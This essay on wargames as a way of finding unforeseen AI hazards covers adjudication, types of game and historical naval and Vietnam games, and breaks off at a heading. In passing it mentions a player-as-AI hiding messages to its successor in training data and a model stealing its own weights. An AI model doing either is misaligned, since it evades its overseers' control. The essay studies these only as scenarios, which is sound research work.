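# Wargames and tabletop exercises as a way of finding unforeseen AI hazards

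## What is an AI wargame, and what would count as discovering a hazard?

An AI wargame is an exercise in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, and make decisions as very capable AI arrives in the scenario. Wargaming began as a military method, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) dates its modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for playing out battlefield manoeuvres and called it Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". Researchers were trying the method on AI by 2017. Nobody has lived through the arrival of very capable AI, so there is no record to study, and much will depend on how several powerful parties react to one another.

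Some of the people who run these games hope they will give players practice and also reveal hazards, meaning sources of possible harm, that nobody had thought to list. But players may only ever encounter what the designers put there.

### One turn of play

The following turn is invented, though real games run in much the same way.

The game is set in 2029. Four teams sit at separate tables, playing the US government, the Chinese government, an American AI company and a Chinese one. The facilitator, who runs the game, announces that the American company has built a system that does most of the work of its research engineers. The teams have twenty minutes to negotiate, and then each writes down what it will do. The US government orders every American developer to give a copy of its most capable model to a new federal testing office. The American company agrees and asks for faster building permits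 in return. The Chinese company cuts its prices. The Chinese government offers talks on safety standards, but it also tells the facilitator in a private note that its intelligence service will steal the American model from the testing office rather than from the company.

The rules don't cover a burglary at the office of an agency created ten minutes ago. The facilitator reasons that a new agency will have weak security, so she gives the theft a one in two chance of success and rolls a die. The theft succeeds, and she tells only the Chinese government's team. The next turn begins with both governments holding the model and the other government unaware that China has it.

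The news that the facilitator read out was part of the scenario, the situation and sequence of events that the designers give to the players. The testing office and the burglary came from free play, in which participants may attempt any action they can describe. If the organisers had interrupted the game to announce that a newspaper had photographs of the break-in, that would have been an inject, a new event or piece of information introduced during play. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists scripted injects, a live opponent, scarce resources and incomplete information as ways to put players under pressure.

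The facilitator's ruling is an example of adjudication, which means deciding what follows from the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods. In free adjudication, the umpires use their professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data fixed beforehand. In semi-rigid adjudication, they start from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on the outcome. The burglary ruling was free adjudication, with a die representing luck.

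Adjudication matters to any claim of discovery because the umpire's beliefs end up in the record of the game. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, concede that the outcomes of their early unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". In the invented turn, a player thought of the target and the facilitator supplied the weak security. If the organisers later wrote that the game had revealed how easy it is to rob a testing office, that finding would rest partly on the facilitator's opinion and a die roll. Games with rigid rules have the same problem, because the designers write their beliefs into the rules beforehand.

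### From an afternoon's discussion to a week of play

Exercises differ greatly in length and cost. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes. The smallest, called a decision game, is close to a guided discussion. The facilitator gives participants a short prompt, asks what they would do, and then asks why. It takes an hour or two and usually needs no adjudication, because the answers don't affect what comes next. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play. As the term is usually used, it means a group talking through a scenario, often one written in advance, and a single facilitator can generally manage it. A full-scale wargame lasts several days, occasionally more than a week. It can take a year or longer to plan and needs a staff of umpires and note-takers.

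NATO Allied Command Transformation requires that people in a wargame "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions", however long or short the game is. In a discussion of the testing office, someone might well mention theft, and the others would agree before the facilitator moved on to the next question. In the wargame, the Chinese team has the stolen copy and must decide whether to use it, which might reveal the theft. The US team may keep bargaining over a lead it no longer has. As play continues, the players have some chance of encountering dangers that only arise two or three moves later.

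People use the terms "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely, so an exercise's name is a poor guide to what happens in it. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, American and Chinese governments and technology companies race towards radically transformative AI. Its makers call it a tabletop exercise, but its moves have consequences, so it is a wargame by NATO's definition. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, runs the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as senior US officials in a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, runs free-form games in which some participants play the AI systems.

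### What a game is for

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, divided the games that inform policy into four types. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them, system exploration games are used to draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. Games of alternative conditions vary the circumstances to test how people's decisions change. Innovation games are used to find options that break with the status quo, and evaluation games are used to judge players' actions against a standard.

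System exploration looks like the most direct way to find a danger nobody has listed. One player might know how spies get into government buildings and another how AI regulation might work, but neither has had reason to combine the two until they play together. Innovation games can also reveal dangers, even though their designers usually want solutions, because a clever option for one side, such as the folded note, is often a danger to another.

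Alternative conditions suit a narrower kind of finding, because the designers choose which condition to vary and so have already decided roughly where to look. Suppose they run the turn several times with the testing office and several times without it, and the Chinese team steals the model every time, from the office when there is one and from the company when there isn't. They would then have some evidence that the office moves the risk without reducing it. Evaluation is the least promising of the four. The standard has to exist before play begins, so the game can show that a plan fails against a known threat, but it will seldom reveal a threat that the standard's writers overlooked.

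The sponsor's question also limits what a wargame can produce. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises decision-makers that broad, open questions tend to produce areas for future analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Someone hoping to find unlisted hazards should probably ask a broad question and accept that the answer will be a lead to follow up.

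Many exercises have a purpose other than finding hazards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, though they think its open range of actions also makes it useful for exploring possible futures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists tabletop exercises among the steps that could reduce hostility and build trust between states. A game can do either job well without anyone discovering a new hazard. Teaching may even get in the way of discovery, because umpires sometimes moderate outcomes to steer a game towards its training objectives, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes. If every group of players arrives at the same insight, the umpires may have led them to it.

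A drill differs from all four of Bartels's types because it rehearses an emergency that everyone involved already knows about. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns against confusing wargames with exercises that test how well people keep to their training, plans and procedures. An AI company might, for example, rehearse its response to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to check who disconnects the servers, who telephones the government, and how long it takes. The staff may find that a phone number is dead, or that two managers each believe the other has the authority to act. Finding these faults helps the company, but the drill did not uncover the risk of theft, which was its premise. If an employee announced that the model had stolen its own weights, that would disrupt the drill, whereas in free play it would be a move that the facilitator had to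 rule on.

### Three grades of finding

People use the word "discovery" for findings of very different worth, so it helps to grade them.

A new hazard is a danger that comes up in play but appears neither in the game's materials nor in the published lists of the time, such as surveys of AI risk or developers' safety policies. Suppose a player acting as an AI system that its developer is about to replace hides messages to its successor in the text the successor will train on. That move would have been a new hazard before anyone had published the idea, but researchers have since written about it, so it would not count today. Anyone who claims a new hazard therefore needs to say which lists they checked and when those lists appeared. The definition also counts an idea as new if a specialist had thought of it years earlier but never written it down. That seems right for practical purposes, since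 governments and companies can hardly prepare for a danger that one person has kept to themselves.

A new pathway is a previously undescribed route to a danger that people already know. Specialists have worried about the theft of model weights for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games. In the invented turn, the burglary is possible because a safety rule gathers the most valuable models in a building with worse locks than the companies have. That route is a new pathway if nobody had described it before. A new pathway ranks below a new hazard, but it may be more useful, because a regulator can act on it by guarding the building or by testing the models where they are.

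A change of emphasis occurs when players come, through play, to take seriously a danger that specialists already know about. For example, after nearly four years of running the game Intelligence Rising, its three lead facilitators wrote that their concern about an AI race, and in particular about a direct military conflict arising from it, had grown significantly. They already knew such a war was possible. Their concern may have grown because play showed them good reasons for it, or because they had watched such a war happen so many times in a game they helped to design.

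A finding's grade depends on how broadly it is described. The burglary is a long-known hazard if described as "espionage", but almost certainly nobody has listed "theft from a federal testing office during safety talks". People can therefore make a game look more or less inventive by describing its events more narrowly or more broadly. A fair test would be whether the finding requires a precaution that the older description did not. The burglary passes this test because a general warning about espionage would not have led anyone to check the locks at the testing office.

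Surprise is not a criterion for any of the three grades, although players' surprise is the easiest evidence to collect. In the early role-plays that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator ended by asking participants which actions or developments had surprised them. The answers can expose gaps in the facilitator's own knowledge, but surprise depends on what a person knew beforehand. A minister who has never heard of stolen model weights will be surprised by the theft, and an inject can surprise everyone except the person who wrote it. NATO Allied Command Transformation sees little scientific evidence that newcomers notice things that experts miss.

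A surprising lesson can also be false. In an essay on games in military education, Bartels warns of "a very real chance" that role-play will deeply reinforce things that are not correct. If the die had fallen the other way, the players in the invented turn might have left convinced that testing offices are safe. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a wargame can illustrate that something could happen but cannot establish that it probably will. Even a new hazard that passes every check against the published lists is therefore only a candidate when the game ends, and somebody has to look for evidence of it outside the game.

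The absence of surprise also doesn't mean that there was nothing to find. In *Wargaming for Innovation*, Rubel (2019) writes that even a well-run game produces "whispers" that players, umpires and analysts may fail to hear. The team that wrote the folded note may have thought the testing office too obvious a target to mention in the discussion afterwards, and the other three teams did not know about the theft. Unless the facilitator kept the note and somebody later compared it with what was already in print, any new pathway it described would have been lost.

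## Why might a game surprise its own designers, and why might it not?

Wargame designers have argued since the Cold War about whether playing a game can show them anything they did not put into it. The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated this at RAND in 1964, in drafts they circulated by internal mail. Levine was sceptical of crisis games as a research method, while Schelling and Jones defended them. Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, made his sharpest case for them more than twenty years after that exchange.

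### Schelling's impossibility theorem

Thomas Schelling (1987), in *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, grants that games have some ordinary advantages. People memorise the streets of Berlin faster in a game than from a map, and players can try out policies they aren't yet ready to propose seriously. But he admits that none of this shows why ordinary analysis couldn't reach the same insights. To explain why it couldn't, he relies on what he calls an "impossibility theorem": however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

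The theorem covers one person working alone. Schelling concludes that games generate insights that analysis, reflection and discussion cannot, but this conclusion requires further steps that he leaves mostly unstated. Applied to hazards, the full argument is roughly as follows.

1. Some dangers would never occur to the designer of a game, and she cannot list them.
2. Some of those dangers would occur to somebody else.
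3. In a game, that other person acts on the idea, and the designer sees it.
4. The designer therefore learns of dangers that she could not have found through analysis, reflection or discussion.

Schelling's argument that a designer cannot list the dangers that haven't occurred to her is hard to fault, because writing one down would prove that it had. Such dangers very likely exist. But many of them would occur to her if she worked methodically. Suppose the designer of the invented 2029 game had never thought of a burglary at the federal testing office. She would have found it without any players by going through every building that holds a copy of the model and asking how a thief would get in. Schelling's argument applies only to the dangers that remain after that kind of work, and nobody knows how many there are.

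A player is more likely to think of dangers that a game's designer missed if the two have different blind spots. Suppose there are 100 dangers, and the designer and the player would each think of 60. If their blind spots are unrelated, the player will think of about 24 of the 40 that the designer missed. If they trained in the same department and read the same papers, they may think of the same 60, and then the player adds no new ones.

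The player also has to turn the idea into a move, which he might not do if he thinks it rude or against the rules. The designer then has to notice that the move is new to her.

The conclusion is too broad because it also covers discussion. A second person can contribute without a game. For example, the designer could send her scenario to a retired detective and ask him what he would steal. Schelling needs a reason why two people playing against each other would come up with something they would not come up with in conversation, and he had already given one in 1964.

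### The argument at RAND

*Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprinted the exchange, which Levine thought was still relevant. He objected that playing through a scenario makes it more vivid than all the scenarios nobody played, so people leave believing that something plausible is probable. He also complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". Designers have to invent events that lead from the present to the crisis, and the players who respond to them are not like the officials they portray. Levine thought that these two problems together biased games so much that they were a poor source even of hypotheses.

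Schelling replied by narrowing his definition of a game to exercises with at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows everything the other is planning or has found out. Many exercises called games don't meet this definition, including any tabletop exercise whose participants are all on the same side. When two such centres face each other, they can bluff, threaten, bargain and misread what the other has already done. Schelling argued that neither a single person nor a team that plans together can produce a real misunderstanding between two parties. His later essay needs this argument, because two people in open conversation are also a team that plans together.

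He compared the designer to an artist who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist knows where the face is, so she has to show the drawing to someone else to learn how hard it is to find. In the same way, a designer who has thought of the burglary doesn't know whether it would be obvious to a spy. If three Chinese teams out of four choose the testing office within twenty minutes, she has reason to worry more. The burglary isn't a new hazard, since it was already on her list, but she couldn't have worked out alone how obvious it was to other people.

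Jones defended the invented history, arguing that designers who start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment will get a usable crisis three or four years ahead. He thought the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably last, and both did. He claimed only that he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war. The method suits long quarrels between countries better than it suits AI, where the equipment changes most and today's newspapers are a weak guide to it.

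Levine's complaint about ersatz people is much stronger against some findings than others. An American playing a Chinese official may think of robbing the testing office, and that idea is worth checking because the office's security doesn't depend on who thought of it. But if the same player is caught and offers a public apology, that is little evidence of how Beijing would respond. A game with amateur stand-ins is therefore better at finding opportunities for harm than at predicting how a particular government would react. Levine's worry about vividness mostly concerns what players believe afterwards. It is a good reason to distrust a change in what they emphasize, but vividness doesn't stop them from having new ideas during the game.

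### Four ways that play can produce something new

The simplest source of surprise is an opponent who thinks differently from the designers, perhaps because he has different goals rather than different knowledge. Suppose the designers of the 2029 game write a rule, as a precaution, that suspends a model for a week after any credible report of dangerous behaviour. The player running the Chinese company, whose job is to win customers, realises he can use the rule to shut down a competitor and starts sending in anonymous reports about the American model. The designers know the rule better than he does, but they didn't foresee this because none of them had a motive to abuse it.

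New dangers can also come from combinations of moves that are harmless separately. If four teams each have ten sensible actions available, a designer can read through all forty in an afternoon, but the teams can combine them in 10,000 ways in a single turn and 100 million ways over two turns. For example, the US government might require a switch that cuts the power to every large data centre in the country, while in the same turn the American company moves some of its work to a cheaper data centre abroad. A copy of the model would then be running where the switch can't reach it, which neither team intended. One game follows only one of the 100 million paths, so it is not a search of them, but the players' good sense steers it towards combinations that people might really choose, which a random sample wouldn't do.

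A game can also surprise its designers by forcing players to commit to decisions. In a discussion about a dangerous model that helps to run the electricity grid, everybody may agree that the president should order a shutdown. In a game, the player acting as president has to sign the order. She asks which hospitals will lose power, nobody at the table knows, and she leaves the model running. The group has discovered that the power to shut the model down is of little use without a list of what depends on it, which nobody had asked for during the discussion.

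In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) distinguish the presented narrative, which the designers write, from the constructed narrative, which the players make through their actions and decisions. They argue that a game is closer to real experience than a novel is, because players have to act on its events and readers can't. Their evidence from brain science is thin. In one experiment they cite, students who read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who read a plain one. They say themselves that this "doesn't prove much".

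Commitment in a game can also mislead. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, observes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. They know that it's a game and that it will end at a fixed point, so they don't have to plan for what comes afterwards. If a player launches an attack on the last turn, it may be only because the game is about to end.

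Schelling's 1964 reply depends on hidden information as the source of novelty. Suppose the Chinese government, worried by a test result, quietly halts its largest training run. The US team learns from satellite pictures that the data centre is using less power, concludes that the Chinese have finished training, and orders the American company to release its own model early. Schelling was especially interested in what moves convey. He regarded the 1962 blockade of Cuba as President Kennedy's best way of showing his intentions to Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The Chinese halt also conveys something, but the US team mistakes a precaution for the end of training and responds recklessly.

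A novelist could invent that misunderstanding, but she couldn't find out whether someone who saw only the power figures would really draw the wrong conclusion, because she already knows the right one. A game can test this by giving teams different facts, and this is its clearest advantage over a conversation in which everyone has the same facts. An organiser who briefs all the teams together loses that advantage.

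### Six places where the designers' assumptions get in

All of these sources of novelty depend on the players, but the designers decide much of what the players encounter and what happens to their ideas.

A game may fail to surprise its designers because the scenario they wrote steers the players. In the 2029 game, the facilitator might announce that the American company is six months ahead. The teams would then spend the day protecting the lead, stealing it or bargaining over it, and the organisers might report that theft was the players' main concern. If five companies had been level, or if anyone could have downloaded an equally good model for free, theft would hardly have come up. A single number can have the same effect. Perla and McGrady criticise Dark Winter, a 2001 American exercise about a smallpox attack, for assuming that each infected person would infect ten others. They consider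 that rate far too high, and it made the epidemic almost unstoppable.

The roles in a game determine who can cause trouble. Suppose an AI company pays for a game and asks for roles for its chief executive, its head of safety and two government ministers. Nobody plays the sales director who would like to hide a bad test result. The game may then reveal many foreign threats but no dishonesty within the company. Perla and McGrady call this error "the sanitary fantasy", in which nothing goes badly wrong on one's own side and no one misbehaves. Their example is Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused prisoners. They doubt that the designers of a game about the Iraq war would have thought to include such abuse, though it changed how the Arab world saw the United States. They think adding an enemy team that can act freely reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because even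 experts playing the enemy are "slaves to their own worldviews".

Players who must choose from a list of actions can't do anything that isn't on it. Suppose each company team receives eight cards, with actions such as "hire researchers", "improve security" and "lobby the government". A player who is losing the race wants to publish his model's weights so that nobody else can profit from the lead. There's no card for that, so he hires researchers, and his idea never appears in the record of moves. Free play avoids this problem in principle, but organisers often restrict players to keep a game on course. Rubel writes that when organisers stop the enemy team from taking reasonable actions, the players can grow cynical and disengage, and their later decisions are then no longer a serious attempt to win.

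Adjudication can put the designers' expectations into the results even when the players do something nobody expected. Suppose that by lunchtime the American and Chinese teams have agreed on a good system of mutual inspection, but the afternoon session is about managing a crisis, and two ministers are coming to watch it. The facilitator rules that the inspectors overlooked a secret data centre, so the crisis can start as planned. Nobody has cheated, but the organisers would be wrong to report that inspection proved unreliable, because the facilitator made that ruling to keep the game on schedule.

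Rubel says that under free adjudication, umpires sometimes start with the situation that the sponsor's objectives require and work backwards to what must have happened to produce it. He illustrates the danger with two imaginary naval games in which the enemy sinks several ships of one type. In one of the games, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports, so the losses there are not evidence that the ship type is weak.

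Rubel gives more weight to the outcomes of games with rigid rules, provided the rules represent reality well, because nobody can steer the outcome once play has begun. But dice can still produce nonsense. In a teaching game at the US Naval War College, a small fleet destroyed a larger one by scoring five hits in a row. Each hit required a one or a two on a ten-sided die, so the chance of five in a row was one in 3,125. An exasperated student called it "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Such a fluke would barely affect the average of a thousand games, but organisers run most wargames only once.

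The choice of players matters at least as much as the rules. When RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built separate nuclear games in the 1950s, the mathematicians were quick to launch and the social scientists showed restraint, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). The two divisions' games also differed, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the players, but it does show how much a result can depend on which department runs the game.

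Inviting the same people repeatedly creates a subtler problem. Suppose a retired trade official attends twelve AI games and warns about the smuggling of computer chips at each one. Someone summarising the series could truthfully write that smuggling came up in all twelve. Readers would assume that twelve groups had reached the same view independently, although the same official raised it each time. Rubel describes a large military organisation that made this mistake. It gave more weight to findings that recurred across games, but it was counting comments by senior experts, many of whom went from one game to the next.

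Finally, the wording of the written report can change the standing of a finding. "One team bribed an inspector, and the facilitator allowed it" fairly describes a move, but a busy reader will remember the version that makes a claim about the world, "Inspectors are vulnerable to bribery". Levine warned in 1964 that if a result appears in language that people could read as a confirmed policy conclusion, there is "a substantial chance that it will be ...". The report's author can also lose a discovery. An expert on chips may give smuggling four pages and cover the false reports against the American model in half a line, as an example of commercial rivalry. Rubel adds that sponsors have trouble accepting results that threaten their budgets or their doctrine, so he wants someone without a stake in the outcome to do the analysis.

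### What kind of knowledge comes out

None of this refutes Schelling's argument. Even if a scenario is slanted and its umpire opinionated, a player may still think of something that nobody involved had considered. But the six entry points undermine any inference about the real world from how often something happened in a game, or how it turned out.

Edward Parson (1996), in *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, drew a similar division from his work on environmental negotiations. He assessed games as experiments, as lessons for decision-makers, as a stimulus to creativity, and as a way of integrating knowledge from several fields. He argued that complex games make poor experiments because nobody can repeat them under controlled conditions. He was doubtful about using them to teach decision-makers the essentials of a problem, since this assumes that the designers have built in insights that are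 true, important and lasting, and that the participants don't already know better. He thought using games to integrate knowledge was promising but had seldom been tried. He saw the games of his time as valuable mostly for creativity and fresh insight.

Parson's condition for that was a sober, critical discussion after play, in which the participants may attack the design itself and test its lessons against their own experience. In the bribery example, a former inspector among the players could point out that inspectors work in pairs and change partners every week. Her objection might overturn the finding, or improve it by making someone ask what happens when both partners take the money. In a game meant as an experiment or a lesson, the designers would have less reason to listen to her.

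Rubel attributes the limits of a game's results to the kind of problem games address. He borrows a scale from John Hanley, whose 1991 dissertation ordered problems by how much about them is unknown. The scale runs from engineering problems in which every element is known, through problems that involve chance and problems that depend on an opponent's free choice, to situations people understand so poorly that they can't say what the important elements are. Hanley called this last condition structural indeterminacy, and he regarded wargames as a loosely structured tool for loosely structured problems. The arrival of very capable AI surely belongs at that end of the scale. Rubel concludes that a game yields "indicative" knowledge. At best it indicates what is possible and which causes might lead to which effects, and a person then has to judge whether any of it applies.

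Playing the game more times would not test the facilitator's estimate. If she kept giving the burglary a one in two chance, about fifty of a hundred attempts would succeed, which would only reproduce her guess. A panel of experts or a detailed computer model might give a better estimate, but the improvement would come from what the experts or programmers knew about locks and guards, not from playing the game. The game has given the organisers a new hypothesis, that a thief would go to the testing office rather than the company, but it cannot show that the office is easy to rob.

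Rubel does allow for some knowledge that isn't conditional, namely facts about the real people and organisations taking part. In one homeland security exercise, officers of a state emergency agency learned that they had to request federal help formally and couldn't expect it to arrive unasked, which is also true in a real disaster. Likewise, if the players in the shutdown game are the officials who would have to give the order, and none of them knows which hospitals depend on the model, the organisers have found a real gap in the government's knowledge. If the players are graduate students, the organisers would still have to ask the government whether its officials know.

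## Have military and political wargames found dangers nobody had listed?

Schelling argued that players can think of dangers a game's designer could never list, but he did not estimate how often they do. Defenders of wargaming often cite a famous example from military history, but five of the best-known games show less than their reputations suggest. The surviving evidence doesn't show that players in any of the five found a new hazard. One or two games may have produced a new pathway to a known hazard, and several changed what the participants took seriously.

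To judge whether a finding from a 1942 naval wargame was new, one has to compare it with the war plans, tactics, intelligence reports and earlier games of the time, because nobody then published lists of naval hazards the way researchers now publish surveys of AI risk.

### The US Navy's games of war with Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played wargames. Many of the later games followed War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for defeating Japan. Chester Nimitz studied there in 1922–23 and commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In a 1960 lecture at the college, he said that officers had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in the real war surprised him, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics" (Sea History, 2020), in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

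Sea History notes that Nimitz was playing to his audience. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, treats the remark as part of a "myth" that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well. The historian Craig Symonds has retold it in a weaker form, saying that the games had anticipated "at some level" every event Nimitz met, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*.

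The weaker form of the claim is easier to believe, but almost any event would satisfy it. If aircraft sank a carrier in one game out of fifty, every carrier lost in the real war would count as anticipated at some level, whether or not the game suggested a way to prevent the loss.

War with Japan was the premise of these games, so nobody discovered that danger by playing them. The faculty also wrote their best estimates of American and Japanese capabilities into the rules, so a student who learned in play that aircraft could cripple a fleet was partly learning what his teachers already believed. Even so, the Hoover Institution credits the games with challenging the navy's assumptions about a Pacific campaign and pushing it to invest in aircraft carriers and amphibious forces. Many students first thought about how aircraft or submarines would affect naval war when they played a game. This changed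 what they emphasized, which was perhaps very valuable because they later ran the war.

If Nimitz was right that the games failed to anticipate kamikaze attacks, they missed the Pacific war's clearest example of a hazard nobody had listed. American students played the Japanese side, under rules based on what ships and aircraft could do, so the games were unlikely to include pilots killing themselves on purpose.

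The evidence for this is an old admiral's tribute to his college, made 15 years after the war. Comparing the dated records of the games with what happened later could test the claim, but a speaker at the Hoover Institution has pointed out that not all the records survive.

### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

In early 1942, German submarines (U-boats) were sinking merchant ships in convoys bound for Britain. The Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit to train convoy escort officers and work on tactics. Gilbert Roberts, a former gunnery officer whom the navy had discharged as medically unfit, ran the unit with staff mostly from the Women's Royal Naval Service.

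The title of Parkin's (2020) article, *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*, sums up the popular story. The staff recreated an attack on a convoy, using the floor as a board. In Sky History's version, *U-Boat War Gamers*, staff member Jean Laidlaw realised that the U-boats dived deep after firing, let the convoy pass over them and surfaced behind it, away from the escorts. Roberts also believed that the U-boats fired from inside the convoy, between the lines of merchant ships. The unit then devised a countermeasure called Raspberry, in which the escorts searched for the attacker close to the convoy.

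If the story is true, the unit found a new pathway. The navy already knew that U-boats attacked convoys at night, but not where they fired from or how they got away. The answer required the escorts to search in a different place.

In *Western Approaches Tactical Unit* (2025), Christopher Carlson of the Admiralty Trilogy Group, a publisher of naval wargames, checks the story against Admiralty files and German sources. He traces both published books on the unit to Roberts's unpublished memoirs. Roberts wrote most of them in the 1960s, more than twenty years after the war, when his health and memory were failing. Carlson says German documents and biographies of U-boat commanders contradict Roberts about which torpedoes the U-boats used, where they fired from and whether they submerged afterwards.

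Raspberry was also less original than the story suggests. Frederic Walker, an escort commander, had already created a night manoeuvre called Buttercup, in which several escorts searched together to force a U-boat under water. Raspberry extended the response from one side of the convoy to its whole perimeter. It also had the escorts turn inwards and begin with ASDIC (British sonar) rather than a search by eye. One of Walker's biographers wrote in 1948 that Buttercup had some defects but was the forerunner of the drills that the unit worked out and passed on to crews at sea.

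Carlson supports his claim about the manoeuvres better than his claim about U-boat tactics. He shows the Admiralty's diagrams of Buttercup and Raspberry, which are visibly similar. His slides state his conclusion about German tactics in one sentence, without quoting the documents behind it. It seems safe to credit the unit with improving a known countermeasure, but not with discovering how U-boats attacked.

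Both could be true if Roberts was wrong about the enemy. A search all around a convoy might find a nearby U-boat whatever route it had taken. The unit could therefore have produced a useful drill from a mistaken explanation, so the drill's success at sea would not have shown that the explanation was right.

Roberts also adjudicated the games. In a well-known anecdote, Admiral Sir Max Horton played the submarine against Janet Okell, a young member of the staff, and lost five times in a row to a new search pattern. Carlson thinks that Roberts skewed the results, and he notes that Horton's biographer tells the story differently. Carlson has no such doubts about the unit's teaching. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between 1942 and 1945, many of whom had no previous training in hunting submarines.

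### The Japanese game before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to wargame their plan for seizing Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Japan lost four aircraft carriers in the real attempt a month later. According to the popular story, the game predicted the disaster, but an umpire overruled the result. The US Navy's history office, the Naval History and Heritage Command, repeats this story in *H-006-1*. In its account, the player commanding the American side did "exactly what Nimitz did", and the umpire then ruled his actions impossible and restored the lost Japanese ships.

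Rob Doane, curator of the Naval War College Museum, gives a more careful account in the museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). The American player sent bombers from the airfield on Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, the chief umpire, reduced the nine hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* was still ruled sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operation.

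Nimitz's decisive move was to have carriers waiting in ambush north-east of Midway. In Doane's account, the player instead attacked with bombers based on the atoll, and so did not do exactly what Nimitz did.

Ugaki's ruling may also have been reasonable. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers from high altitude, and all of them missed. Dive bombers sank the carriers. The dice had therefore produced roughly the right losses, but from the wrong kind of attack. A commander who took the result literally might have strengthened his defences against high-altitude bombers and still lost his fleet to dive bombers.

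The incident does not seem to have revealed a new hazard. Japanese officers already knew that aircraft could sink ships, since Japanese aircraft had attacked Pearl Harbor five months earlier. At most, the game could have made them take an American air attack more seriously. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, two historians of the battle whom Doane quotes, call the game "four days of scripted silliness". The officers seem to have expected it to confirm the plan.

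Even the reversed ruling is known only from Fuchida Mitsuo, a naval airman who attended the game and published his account in 1951. No records of the game survive. Doane notes that scholars have since caught Fuchida in several errors. For example, he claimed that Japanese aircraft at Midway were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records place them in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*. These errors don't prove that he invented the dice roll, but nobody else has confirmed it.

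### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The SIGMA games are far better documented, because many of their reports survive. According to the Hoover Institution, the Pentagon ran ten of them between 1962 and 1967, all about the growing conflict in South-East Asia. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a game played on 6–9 April 1964, before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The designers wanted to test how well America's proposed strategies would work as the conflict escalated. Three teams of about 15 people made two moves each under free adjudication.

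Schneider and Ganz read the archives of the series for *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (2024). They report that in every game the American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and that this failed every time. The games also pointed to a long war that would be hard to contain and would cause political trouble in the United States. The actual war closely resembled these results.

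Much of what the 1964 SIGMA games showed about Vietnam was already on record. After the Pentagon's first SIGMA game, in 1962, the team playing the communist side explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", and the lesson drawn was that American troops, once sent in, would be there for some time. People outside the games were also pessimistic. According to a Hoover Institution event report, RAND researchers told a senior Pentagon official in 1964 that many South Vietnamese saw their government as an American puppet. He replied that if the researchers were right, the United States was fighting on the wrong side.

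Some of the most prophetic statements came from the people running the games, not the players. In 1964 the game's director gave his own judgement that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" from air attacks and commando raids. He was writing about the punishment that South Vietnam could deliver at the time, which was much less than the American bombing that people cite the line as forecasting. Two years later, the organisers wrote that American public opinion might matter more than the US team had indicated.

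This makes the agreement between the games less impressive than it looks. Schneider and Ganz stress that the findings stayed the same while the scenarios, rules and players changed. But if the umpires of each game doubted that bombing would work, they could have produced the same result every time. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief and one of the players, complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. The war suggests that the umpires were closer to the truth than he was, but the repeated results don't show that playing the games improved their judgement.

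The SIGMA games provide the best evidence of a change of emphasis, because two senior officials wrote at the time that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation. They were John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. In 1964 Ball asked the Secretary of State why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent wargame had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Ball turned out to be right, but "demonstrated" is too strong a word for the result of a game with free adjudication.

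### Millennium Challenge 2002

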